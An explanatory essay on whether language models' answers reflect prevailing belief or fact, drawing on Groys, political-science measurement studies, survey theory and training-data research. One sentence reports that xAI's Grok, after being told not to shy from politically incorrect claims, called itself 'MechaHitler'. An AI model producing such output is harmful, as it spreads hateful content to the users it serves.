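# Language models as Zeitgeist machines: whether their answers track public belief or truth, and what that means for measurement

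## What it means to call a language model a Zeitgeist machine

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, using patterns learned from an enormous collection of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people put questions to them much as they would consult a reference work. Some writers think the answers instead reflect the prevailing belief of the time, meaning whatever people widely hold or say in journalism, commentary and everyday talk, and not facts that anyone has checked. The philosopher and art critic Boris Groys (2023) and his *From Writing to Prompting* are the source of the name "zeitgeist-machine", from the German for the spirit of an age. Prevailing belief and fact often agree, so the claim matters only where the two differ. It matters a good deal to researchers who have begun to use models as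 measuring instruments.

Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, asked ChatGPT to compare every pair of US senators who served between 2019 and 2021. For two Republicans, the question began "Based on past voting records and statements, which senator is more conservative". On DW-NOMINATE, the standard scale of US legislators' positions, estimated from roll-call votes, Mike Lee of Utah is at the conservative extreme and Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, ranks 38th. On the scale built from ChatGPT's answers, McConnell ranks second and Lee lower. Wu and colleagues suspect that senators' public stances towards Donald Trump explain such gaps. A researcher using McConnell's score therefore has to decide whether it reflects his votes or his reputation, even though the question mentioned only voting records and statements.

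McConnell's place between left and right, like any senator's, is a latent position, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and researchers must estimate it from indicators. A behaviour-based measure uses what the senator does, such as his votes, the words in his floor speeches and the links he shares online. A perception-based measure uses how others see him, as when activists rate senators or donors give money to candidates whose views they think are close to their own. Votes can distort the estimate. For example, Bernie Sanders sometimes votes against the Democrats, which moves him towards the centre of the roll-call scale, although activists name him among the most liberal senators.

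An answer tracks something if it would change when that thing changed and everything else stayed the same. Suppose McConnell's votes had drifted to the centre while newspapers went on describing him as before. An answer about his politics would change if it tracked his votes, but not if it tracked his reputation.

### Groys's argument

Groys approached the subject through authorship. In an essay for the art journal e-flux, he begins with the physical misery of writing and asks what remains for a writer to do once machines can produce text. He answers that the writer writes prompts, the text a user gives a model to respond to. An industrial machine starts when someone pushes a button, whereas a language model needs an instruction in words, and Groys regards the output as an interpretation of those words.

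Calling a language model a Zeitgeist machine depends heavily on the idea that it interprets its prompts. Unlike stones, which obey gravity today as they always did, people interpret the laws of a state before they obey or break them, and their interpretations have changed radically over time. Anything that interprets therefore has a history, including a model if it interprets its prompts. Groys thinks this history comes mainly from the accumulated writing behind the model, which gains and loses texts over time, though he grants that the model's technology and level of training also shape what it produces. Someone who writes a prompt and reads the result can then see how the prompt "is understood and interpreted at this particular historical moment". Groys attributes this understanding to "the whole civilization in which I live" rather than to any individual or group.

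Every reader sees only a small, narrow part of all existing text, while a language model has processed vastly more. One person can therefore prompt a model to investigate and diagnose the spirit of the age.

The step from interpretation to history is shaky. Groys's idea that models interpret comes from prompting manuals, which loosely describe the AI as understanding what the user intends. But his conclusion doesn't need that idea. If a model's answers depend on a body of text, they will differ when the text differs, whether or not we call the process interpretation. A larger gap is that he never compares the answers with checked facts, because his subject is culture. The stronger claim, that models return prevailing belief and not fact, goes beyond his essay and needs its own evidence.

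Groys also denies that the zeitgeist-machine is the vox populi, the voice of the people, or what others call the hive mind. People have access to writing, but they also live among animals, oceans and stars, while a model has only a mass of written and recorded documents. A tenant, for example, knows what happened to her rent and how her neighbours talk about the mayor, though she may never have written about either. A pollster can ask her, but a model has only what somebody put on record. The zeitgeist-machine is therefore closer to published opinion, which is what people say in print and online weighted by the amount of text, than to public opinion, which is the distribution of beliefs across a population.

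Groys gives a different reason in *Monstrosity of Zeitgeist*, a text on the illustrations that the novelist Vladimir Sorokin made with AI for his book *Blue Lard*. He writes that the spirit of an age "does not speak with one voice" and is full of ruptures and contradictions. That should worry anyone who treats a single reply as a reading of the age, since one fluent paragraph can hide disagreements in the underlying text. In the earlier essay, he suggested using paradoxical and provocative prompts to bring the chaos to the surface. The political scientists did nearly the opposite when they asked ChatGPT one plain question about 5,151 pairs of senators, three times for each pair.

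### From the text to the answer

Groys treats training as a single process, but developers build a model in stages, and each stage bears differently on his claim. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains the stages plainly in *Consensus machines*, a November 2025 essay published by Skeptical Science.

The first stage of training, pretraining, best fits the Zeitgeist picture. In it, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. For GPT-3, the model on which OpenAI built the early ChatGPT, this was pages from the open web, two sets of books and Wikipedia. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. As a result, Hausfather explains, common and consistent answers become more likely, and rare or newly emerging ones less likely.

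Post-training then shapes how the model answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, people rank the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Hausfather thinks this pushes models further towards the mainstream, because it collapses many plausible replies into one that seems good and safe. But developers also train models on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming problems, where a wrong answer isn't rewarded, however popular it is. Post-training can therefore make answers more typical or more correct, depending on what it rewards.

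Some models can also look up documents while answering, which is called retrieval. A model with a search tool places passages from current sources alongside the prompt, and its answer shifts towards whatever those sources support, whether they are newspaper columns or official tables of votes. A developer can also add standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which can lead to answers that don't represent what the public believes. After Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its model Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler".

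Without retrieval, a model's knowledge stops at its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. For the ChatGPT version that compared the senators, this was September 2021. The "historical moment" that a model reflects is often earlier than its cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used the verb tenses that models associate with different years to infer which year they implicitly treat as the present. In eight of thirteen models this implied year was one or two years before the cutoff year, in four it matched, and in one it was a year later. Llama 3.1-8B, whose training text ends in December 2023, had an implied year of 2022.

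Models show a related lag on cultural attitudes. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested six models on how these attitudes differ between periods. The models got the direction of the larger shifts right but underestimated their size, and naming a year in the prompt did not reliably help. This is roughly what one would expect from models trained on many years of writing at once, though the result does not establish the cause. It is evidence against the idea that a model precisely reflects the attitudes of its own time.

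### Kindred descriptions

Hausfather calls models "consensus machines". By consensus he means the distribution of answers that the training data and later adjustments make likely, which "isn't a vote of experts". He still welcomes the effect. He observes that even Grok is surprisingly consistent in giving scientifically accurate answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution, which divide the American public along ideological lines. If models simply reproduced the American public's beliefs, as a crude version of the Zeitgeist claim holds, we would expect their answers on vaccines to be as divided as that public. Their answers are closer to those in the journals, newspapers and government reports that Hausfather thinks models weight more heavily.

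Ethan Zuckerman's *Gramsci's Nightmare* (2025) starts from the same unevenness in the text but is less cheerful about it. It draws on Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist who argued in his prison notebooks that schools, newspapers and churches sustain an unjust order by making it seem like common sense, which he called cultural hegemony. Zuckerman agrees that models ingest "a civilization's worth of texts", but argues that bloggers, Wikipedia editors and other early contributors to the open internet wrote a disproportionate share of them. His own blog ranks 42,458th among the sources in C4, a web collection that developers widely use for training, and he is uncomfortable that it ranks so high. Indonesian, with some 200 million speakers, has too little text online to contribute much to a model. If he is right, Groys's "whole civilization" is only the part that publishes in a handful of languages.

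Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare models to markets and bureaucracies in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. A price compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number that buyers can use without understanding those facts. The compression is lossy, meaning that it discards detail that can't be recovered from the result. A price can inform buyers very well about scarcity and still leave out the harm from carbon emissions. Farrell and colleagues see models as summaries of human writing in this sense. The comparison is useful because it shows how a summary can be informative and still systematically leave things out, a possibility that talk of "belief versus fact" tends to obscure.

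The literary scholar Leif Weatherby prefers the word "ideology". His April 2023 essay in Jacobin, *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine*, argues that ChatGPT and similar systems bring ideology to the surface in quantitative form for the first time. According to a later review on the CIA's website, his book *Language Machines* argues that models make meaning out of patterns while embedding cultural assumptions at scale. Weatherby told the interviewer Robin Manley that anyone who queries a model is sampling "a slice through a recent state of language as text". He suspects that the slice heavily favours the present, which is in tension with the lags that the two 2026 studies found.

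*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) comes close to Groys's view with its phrase "techno-semiotic machine", and adds a point he leaves out. A model draws on an immense archive of human writing, and people then interpret, verify and use what it produces. On this view, checking an answer is a separate job that falls to whoever receives it.

### The political scientists' version

A first version of the senator study appeared in March 2023, some months before Groys's essay, so the method did not come from his phrase. Wu and colleagues developed it because data were scarce. Most sessions of Congress hold no votes on gun control, for example, so a scale based on behaviour has nothing to measure. They reasoned that the training text already contained the missing information, including "widely-held perceptions as reported by journalists and other content publishers". They concluded that ChatGPT's answers combine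 senators' behaviour with perceptions of them, but they could not tell how the model weighs the two.

Two years later, the lead researcher argued more firmly that models' answers reflect perception. In *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, Wu (2025) grants that models hold information about what political actors do, but judges that asking a model about them is "much closer to perception-based measures". He therefore asked explicitly about reputation, having the models compare pairs of US federal agencies and choose which "is perceived to be more liberal". He also used the models' knowledge cutoff to avoid hindsight. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency began mass layoffs at federal agencies in early 2025, so any expert who rates the agencies now knows which ones suffered, while models released before the layoffs do not.

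Whether a score reflects votes or reputation is a question of validity, which is whether an instrument measures what its users say it measures. Reliability is whether it gives the same reading twice. The senator scale is highly reliable, with a correlation of at least 0.997 between any two of the three full runs, where 1 means perfect agreement. But a model that merely repeated a senator's reputation could be just as consistent as one that had learned his voting record, so the correlation can't show which the scale measures. McConnell's second place might be a valid measure of his standing among people who write about Congress but not of how he votes.

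Researchers can compare a model's scale of senators with other scales, some based on votes and some on activists' ratings, but they can't do this for a trait no one has measured before. For example, Wu also had a model compare agencies by how much people see them as producers or supporters of knowledge, and no earlier measure of that exists. He considers surveying experts after the fact but concedes that this would be an imperfect test, because their answers would be influenced by the hindsight he used models to avoid.

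## The difference between public opinion, punditry, expert consensus and truth

Anyone testing whether language models repeat prevailing belief first has to say whose belief they mean and what else the answers might track. In a 2025 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, Americans' guesses of the share of the US federal budget spent on foreign aid averaged 26%. A model that answers about 1% is unlikely to have learned that figure from the public, but it could have learned it from budget tables, economists or newspaper articles.

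### What an answer might track

A fact is how things stand, whatever anyone believes. Expert consensus is the view shared by most people with recognised competence on a question. It is usually an outsider's best guide to the facts, but it is still a belief, and whole professions have been wrong. In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) imagine a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500. It would put the earth at the centre of the universe and would never gather the observations that Galileo later made.

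Public opinion, meaning what a good survey would find, is a distribution of beliefs, so a single answer can't match it. In KFF's poll, 11% of adults put foreign aid at 1% of the budget or less, while 54% guessed more than 10%. A model that answered "26%" would match the average but leave out the spread.

Even a good survey can give different answers about what the public thinks. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's server, points out that "public opinion" refers both to the beliefs people hold and to the responses that imperfect instruments elicit from them. In a KFF poll, 58% of respondents first said the United States was spending too much on foreign aid, and 34% said so after hearing what share of the federal budget it actually receives. A newspaper could report either number as what Americans think.

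In a 1947 paper reprinted in *Symbolic Interactionism* (Blumer, 1969), the American sociologist Herbert Blumer doubts that adding up individual answers gives public opinion at all. He argues that opinion forms when unions, companies, farmers' organisations and other groups take stands and press them on the people who make decisions. Some groups have far more influence than others, but pollsters weight everyone equally and cannot tell whether a respondent has "the position of an archbishop or an itinerant laborer". Blumer accepts that polls predict elections well, because ballots have equal weight, and that sampling suits other things people do individually, such as buying toothpaste or going to the cinema. He suspects that researchers should study public opinion by starting with the legislator or official who has to act on it and tracing how each view reached that person.

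In *La opinion publica no existe* (1992), the Spanish text of a 1972 lecture, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu objects to three assumptions behind every poll. Pollsters assume that anyone can produce an opinion and that all opinions are worth the same. They also assume, by putting one question to everybody, that people agree on which questions are worth asking. This last objection also applies to language models. If a researcher asks a model which of two obscure senators is more conservative, it may well name one, even if hardly anybody has ever compared them.

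The survey definition is still the practical choice for beliefs about aid or crime, which individuals hold and pollsters can count. But a model that doesn't match a poll might still match public opinion in Blumer's sense, because organised groups publish a lot. The match would be rough, because Blumer also includes opinion expressed through lobbying and private meetings, which leave little public text.

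Punditry is the part of published opinion that commentators write, and commentators and officials often present published opinion as the view of the public. According to e-flux's *Pierre Bourdieu on Manufacturing Public Debate*, an excerpt from a 1990 lecture, the public opinion that lawmakers invoke is tacitly that of the majority "or of those who count". In *The Conventional Wisdom*, a passage from *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "conventional wisdom" for ideas that people esteem for their acceptability. He thought familiarity makes such ideas acceptable, stable and easy to predict. Conventional wisdom can be true, but if an idea lasts because it is familiar, commentators may repeat it long after the facts have changed.

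People also have beliefs about what other people believe. *Policing Opinions*, an article on the sociology of public opinion, counts the mutual knowledge that people "hold, or think they hold, about each other" as one sense of opinion. A legislator may vote against a gun law she favours because she thinks, perhaps wrongly, that her constituents oppose it. When Wu asked models which federal agency "is perceived to be more liberal", he was asking for a belief of this kind. An expert could answer correctly and still think the perception is mistaken.

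### Agreement and tracking

Suppose one model always gives the prevailing belief and another always gives the true answer. The two give the same answer whenever the prevailing belief is true, as with the belief that Paris is the capital of France. Such questions therefore can't show whether a model tracks belief or truth, no matter how many are asked.

Tracking requires an answer to change with its target while everything else stays the same. To test whether a model's answer about crime tracks the facts, we should imagine crime rising and let the records that come from checking it, such as police tables, change too, while holding fixed what the public and the commentators believe. If the model then answered that crime had risen, it would be tracking the fact. The records must be allowed to change because a model that can't look anything up learns about the world only through its training.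 If every document about crime stayed as it was, the model's answer couldn't change, and the Zeitgeist claim would be true of every such model by definition.

Munn and colleagues argue that a model of this kind has no procedure for comparing a statement with reality. Even if they are right, its answers can track reality when other people have made the comparison and written down the result. The machine trained on texts from before 1500 fails because nobody had yet written down what Galileo saw.

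American beliefs about crime provide something close to a natural experiment in whether public opinion tracks the truth. Every autumn Gallup asks people whether crime has risen over the past year. *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (Asher, 2026) reports that the share who said yes fell below half in 2025 and 2026, for the first time since 2001. So at least half said crime was rising in both 2020 and 2024. They were right about murder in 2020, when the rate rose from 5.0 to 6.6 per 100,000 people, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). But in 2024 the rate of every violent and property offence in the FBI's summary fell. The public's answer in 2020 therefore agreed with the truth about murder without tracking it much.

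Americans' answers about whether crime has risen seem to mostly track which party holds the White House. Between the 2024 and 2026 polls, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, in January 2025. The share of Republicans who said crime had risen dropped from 90% to 35%, while the share of Democrats who said so went up from 29% to 45%. Crime fell throughout this period and fell faster in 2025, which may explain part of the Republican shift, but if both parties' beliefs had tracked crime, they would have moved in the same direction. The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, describes the same pattern in earlier presidencies. Republicans were more likely to see crime rising under Barack Obama and Biden than under George W. Bush or Trump, and the reverse was true of Democrats.

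### Three questions on which belief and fact differ

To separate the targets, a researcher needs questions whose answers would depend on the target. The table lists three such questions. Its entries for published opinion are expectations about what the text contains and aren't based on a count. Adding a column for what people think others believe would require polls that ask respondents to guess one another's answers.

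| Question | Public opinion | Published opinion | Expert consensus | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the US budget goes to foreign aid? | 26% on average, in KFF's poll | About 1% where a text gives a figure | About 1% | About 1% before the cuts of 2025 |
| Did US crime rise over the past year? (November 2026) | 46% say yes, 35% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats | Mixed | No | Reported violent crime down 10.6% in the first half of 2026, according to the FBI |
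| Would capping rents increase the supply of rental homes? | Divided, though caps are popular with many voters | Divided | Mostly no | Depends on the city and the rule |

Americans have long overestimated the share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid. The Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) at Florida State University compared several polls with actual spending and found median guesses above 20%, while the true share stayed near 1%. In a poll of 2,022 voters reported in Reuters' *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid* (2026), over a third put aid at 20% of the budget. Reuters and KFF both print the correct figure beside the wrong guesses, as articles on such polls usually do. A model that answers "about 1%" is therefore not repeating the average American's guess, but its answer could be tracking press coverage, expert consensus or the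 truth.

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main US aid agency, which makes a sharper test possible. If foreign aid's share of the federal budget has since moved well away from 1%, the old figure will still appear in many articles. A model that still gives that figure for the current year will then be repeating familiar text rather than tracking the budget.

Whether crime fell in 2025 depends partly on which crimes are counted. The FBI counts offences known to the police, and estimates that violent crime fell 9.3% and property crime 12.4%. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* uses a household survey that includes unreported crimes but not murder. Its preliminary figures show a 25% fall in the rate of violent crime excluding simple assault and a 19% fall in the property crime rate. When simple assault is included, the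 violent crime rate shows no statistically significant change, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Serious Violent Victimization Rate Fell 25% in 2025* (2026) notes. Gallup doesn't define "crime", so one respondent may be thinking of murder and another of car theft. Both fell, but a respondent thinking of scuffles outside bars would have had less reason to say that crime was down.

Published opinion may considerably shape public opinion on crime. The research organisation NORC surveyed 113,000 people around the November 2026 midterm elections. Very few thought crime was a major problem in their own community, but most thought it was a big problem in big cities (Asher, 2026, *What Midterm Voters Said About Crime*). Of the six cities that Gallup's respondents rated least safe, five are on course for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. People know their own community first-hand but rely on others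 for information about distant cities, so we would expect this contrast between local and big-city views if beliefs about distant cities came largely from news and talk. Partisanship could also produce some of it.

Rent control shows how expert consensus can differ from both public opinion and truth. Most economists expect a cap on rents to discourage people from building homes and letting them out, yet many voters favor caps. These voters may accept that a cap will shrink the supply of rental homes but still want one because it protects tenants who already have a lease. A researcher comparing a model's answer with voters' views should therefore ask about the effect on supply, which studies can estimate, rather than whether the policy is a good idea. Researchers can't look up that effect as they can a budget share. Expert consensus is the nearest available substitute for the truth, but a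 model that tracked it would be wrong whenever the economists were.

### Traits that may exist only in how people see them

Foreign aid's share of the budget doesn't depend on what people think it is, but whether an agency is liberal or a university is prestigious may depend on people seeing it that way.

A realist about ideology thinks a senator's ideology is a settled tendency to favour some policies over others, which produces his votes and speeches and, less directly, his reputation. Everyone could be mistaken about it, for instance if he hid his views until his last term. If realists are right, the Zeitgeist claim is a warning to anyone who uses a model to measure ideology, because the model may return the senator's reputation when the researcher wanted to measure the tendency.

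Constructionists hold that such traits consist in how people see and treat whoever has them. Prestige is their best example. A university that nobody admires could still be superb, but it could not be prestigious. For a trait like this, prevailing belief is the fact being measured, so a model that tracks it measures the right thing. The model can still measure it badly, because different groups may hold different beliefs. Employers and professors may rank the same universities differently, and if professors write most of the training text, a model could give their ranking to a researcher who wanted the employers'.

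Ideology seems to be partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of perception. How a senator voted doesn't depend on how anyone sees him, but what counts as conservative depends partly on how people use the word. Wu and colleagues suspect that stances towards Trump explain some of the gaps between ChatGPT's scale of senators and the roll-call scale. A constructionist could reply that those stances have become part of what Americans mean by "conservative", so ChatGPT's scale isn't mistaken where it differs from the votes. A realist would answer by defining the word in advance, for example as support for lower taxes and lighter regulation, so that a senator's position no longer depends on how people see him.

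Sociologists have had much the same dispute about public opinion. *Policing Opinions* contrasts those who regard it as an artefact, such as Bourdieu, with those who define it as whatever polls measure. Blumer holds a third view, that public opinion is real but polls miss it. He is especially critical of the idea that it "consists of what public opinion polls poll". He argues that pollsters who say this have declined to describe what they are measuring, and so have no right to present their results as public opinion in the ordinary sense. His objection applies equally to a researcher who defines a senator's ideology as whatever score a model gives the senator.

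Wu's wording for federal agencies avoids much of the difficulty by asking about perception. Realists and constructionists can agree that there is a fact about which of two agencies people perceive as more liberal, even if they disagree about whether the agencies have any ideology beyond that. But the wording doesn't specify whose perceptions count, and civil servants, journalists and voters may see the same agency differently.

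## The argument that training on text reproduces prevailing belief

Anyone who thinks a language model's answers track prevailing belief, and not the facts or the views of experts, needs a reason to expect it. The usual reason comes from pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of text.
2. Text contains what people assert, in proportion to how often they write it.
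3. Nothing in pretraining compares an assertion with the world.
4. So on a contested question, the model returns the view that people have written most often.

Munn and colleagues made a similar argument in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. They point to "common token bias", a model's tendency to give answers that are common in its training text. In one study they cite, a model often answered with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was Namibia. The first premise is close to a theorem, but the second and third are only roughly true.

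### Why matching the text gives the lowest loss

At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training algorithm then takes the token that actually came next and computes a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is zero if q was 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. Its average over the whole collection is the cross-entropy loss:

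L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here p(x) is how often x comes next in the text, and q(x) is the model's probability for it. Training adjusts the model to make L as small as possible.

Suppose that many passages answer the same yes-or-no question and 70% of them give the wrong answer. If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of q, its loss is

L = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that gave both answers equal probability would have a loss of 0.69. One that gave the wrong answer 99% probability would have a loss of 1.39, because it would incur a large penalty on every passage with the right answer. A model that had inferred the truth and gave the right answer 99% probability would have the highest loss of the four, 3.23.

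The result holds for any number of possible answers. A model's loss exceeds that of a perfect match by Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)). Since log z is never greater than z − 1, this sum is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of loss "a coverage metric", because a model scores well only by covering as much of the distribution as it can, including minority views.

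Real models don't match their training text exactly, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that doing so would take a prohibitively large amount of data. The mismatch matters most for facts that few people write about. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When they asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Presumably nobody believes any of those dates, so the model returned neither prevailing belief nor truth. The argument therefore applies only to questions that enough people have written about.

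### From a 70% majority to a unanimous answer

The loss determines the model's probabilities, which software then uses to generate a reply. The software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines this adjustment as raising each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

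At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, and the model in the example gives the wrong answer 70% of the time. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, which turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.49 and 0.09. The wrong answer's share is then 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely answer, so the reply is always wrong.

A model's answers can therefore be more uniform than the opinion it learned from. Whether this does harm depends on whether the majority is right. If 70% of the passages had been right, always taking the most likely answer would have removed all the errors. Either way, a researcher who gets the same reply every time can't tell whether the underlying text divided 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

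Some narrowing happens even without lowering the temperature. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared the output of an Olmo model, from the Allen Institute for AI, with its published training data. The output was less varied than the data, and its entropy, a measure of spread, matched that of the data only at a temperature of about 1.9. Even then, the output didn't match the data's distribution and scored worse than the data on two measures of quality. Post-training can narrow answers further, and in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a 2026 paper on simulated survey answers, raising the temperature as far as 1 did not restore the lost spread.

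### How text differs from people

The view that appears most often in text need not be the view that most people hold. Suppose a tenth of a town's residents think the tap water is unsafe and post fifty pages each saying so, while everyone else posts one page calling it safe. About 85% of the pages will then call the water unsafe. A model that matched those pages perfectly would usually give the view held by only a tenth of residents.

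Real collections also take most of their text from a few sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, which OpenAI collected from pages popular on Reddit. Of its 311,000 web domains, 1% supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most. They also cite research showing that relatively few people write most of Wikipedia.

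Developers then change the proportions again before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on a more recent model, describes how the developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They removed spam, adult content, very short pages and anything that a language detector did not recognise as English, which left 38.8 billion. About two thirds of those were exact copies, and removing them along with near-copies left 9.7 billion. For *Gaperon* (2025), a French and English family of models, removing near-copies cut the English web text by 80%.

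Removing copies weakens the link between how often people publish something and how often it appears in training. If 300 newspapers carry an agency report word for word, it may count once, but 300 columnists who make the same point in their own words count 300 times. Removing copies also limits what anyone could gain by flooding the web with them. Many copies contain no claims. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) mentions a drop-down menu of month names that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

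Some developers keep a count of the copies they find. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual collection, used the number of near-copies of each document to help decide how often to repeat it, so wide republication can still increase a text's weight in that collection.

Olmo 3's developers repeat documents according to quality instead. In their example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and use the top 5% seven times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a similar method with twenty quality tiers. "Quality" here means resemblance to examples the developers chose. For Olmo 3, these were largely chatbot conversations, instructions with model answers, and plain-language explanations from Reddit.

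Such a filter does not necessarily favour accurate text. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web articles, and applied it to about 17,600 news articles. It scored factually unreliable outlets as highly as reliable ones. They also ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, where it gave higher scores to schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest; for example, a school's average score rose by one percentage point for every 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree.

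That was an early filter, but later work raises similar doubts. *AboutMe* (2024) found that several filters scored websites differently depending on the authors' social roles and where they lived. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concluded that such classifiers help mainly by removing bad text and may rely on features unrelated to quality.

Language makes a much larger difference. Tamil has about 80 million speakers, but *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a model built for Tamil, reports only about 16 to 19 billion tokens of native Tamil text after duplicates were removed. Olmo 3's pool of English web pages contains more than 8 trillion tokens. A belief that is common in Chennai but rarely written about in English would hardly appear in that pool.

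Political writing in English is uneven as well. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used models to classify samples from four pretraining collections. Only about 5% of documents leaned left or right, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. That split is more uneven than the vote in any recent US presidential election, although not all of the text is American.

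Older text also tends to outweigh new text. Olmo 3's web pages come from 104 crawls ending in December 2024, and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. Olmo 3 and *K2-V2* (2025) both keep the most recent of several near-identical pages, but this doesn't remove older articles that are worded differently. If a minister resigned in December 2024, the collection would still contain years of articles that call her the minister and only a few weeks of articles about her successor.

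Ceron and colleagues also compared how far each collection of training text leaned for or against eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state, with the leanings of the models trained on it. The average correlation was 0.88. This fits the argument, but each correlation rests on only eight policies, and the researchers say the correlation doesn't establish cause. The collections also resembled one another so closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would probably have matched another model's training text almost as well as its own.

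### Facts that get in through the text

The cross-entropy formula contains the text and the model's probabilities but nothing about the world, so in that sense the third premise is correct. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, concludes that even a model that had learned its training text perfectly would repeat its errors.

But answers can still track facts when people have checked a claim before writing it down. Academic documents, many of which report measurements, make up 13.6% of Olmo 3's main training mix. They will have less effect on a question where far more people are repeating what they have heard than have checked it.

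Developers also use known answers when they choose training text. To decide how much of each topic to include, Olmo 3's developers trained many small models on different mixtures and tested how well each predicted the reference answers to benchmark questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They then chose the mixture they expected to do best, which contained far more science and technology than the web does. This method did not check individual assertions, but it favoured mixtures that helped models predict correct benchmark answers, so the chosen text is not a neutral sample of what people write.

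The kind of error matters too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability the models assigned to the correct solution with the total they assigned to all the wrong solutions his error generator could produce. A model that only matched frequencies would assign exactly half of this combined probability to the correct solution.

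When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) gave the correct solution a 59% share. When a single false rule produced all the errors, the share was 49%, so the correct solution had no advantage. The model then usually preferred whichever solution was more frequent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, it preferred the false solution for 72% of problems, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution for 90%.

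A popular misconception resembles the single false rule more than the random errors, because everyone who holds it gives the same wrong answer. If the result carries over, pretraining will tend to remove scattered mistakes and keep shared ones. Whether it does is quite uncertain, because Krestnikov's largest models had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and they learned arithmetic and algebra rather than politics. One false rule of a different design also lost ground to the truth, and he can't fully explain why.

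### The prompt selects the text

The 70% in the worked example is an average over all the relevant passages, whereas a model predicts what comes next in a particular context. Suppose that 80% of the passages come from chat forums, where 85% give the wrong answer, and 20% come from reference works, where 10% do. The overall share of wrong answers is still 70%. At a temperature of 1, a prompt that reads like a forum post would get the wrong answer 85% of the time, and one that reads like an encyclopaedia entry would get it 10% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the encyclopaedia-style prompt would always get the right answer, even though most of the passages give the wrong one.

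Training can teach a model such differences between sources because they help it predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked reported events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were spread at random across articles. A model can therefore lower its loss by detecting signs that a page is unreliable and assigning a higher probability to falsehoods on it. A user can also steer the selection deliberately. Hausfather notes, in the essay that Skeptical Science reposted, that asking for evidence against a hypothesis tends to produce a different answer from asking about the hypothesis directly.

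A model's answers can change even when the prompt and the mix of training text stay the same, so they don't simply follow how often claims appear in that text. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of Olmo 3 from different points in pretraining on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The model switched back and forth between what sounds true and what is true, and further training did not steadily improve it. On a related test, where the examples in the prompt suggested a tempting but wrong pattern for a sum, the larger model's accuracy fell from 81% to zero and returned to 82% within 40 billion tokens of training. The developers had shuffled the training text at random, so its overall make-up can't have changed much over that period. Wen and colleagues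 suspect that the particular documents in each stretch of training influence whether the model relies on shallow patterns or more general ones.

### What remains of the conclusion

This argument concerns pretraining. Later training can reward correct answers directly, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The premise that nothing compares a model's assertions with the world is therefore false for most models people use.

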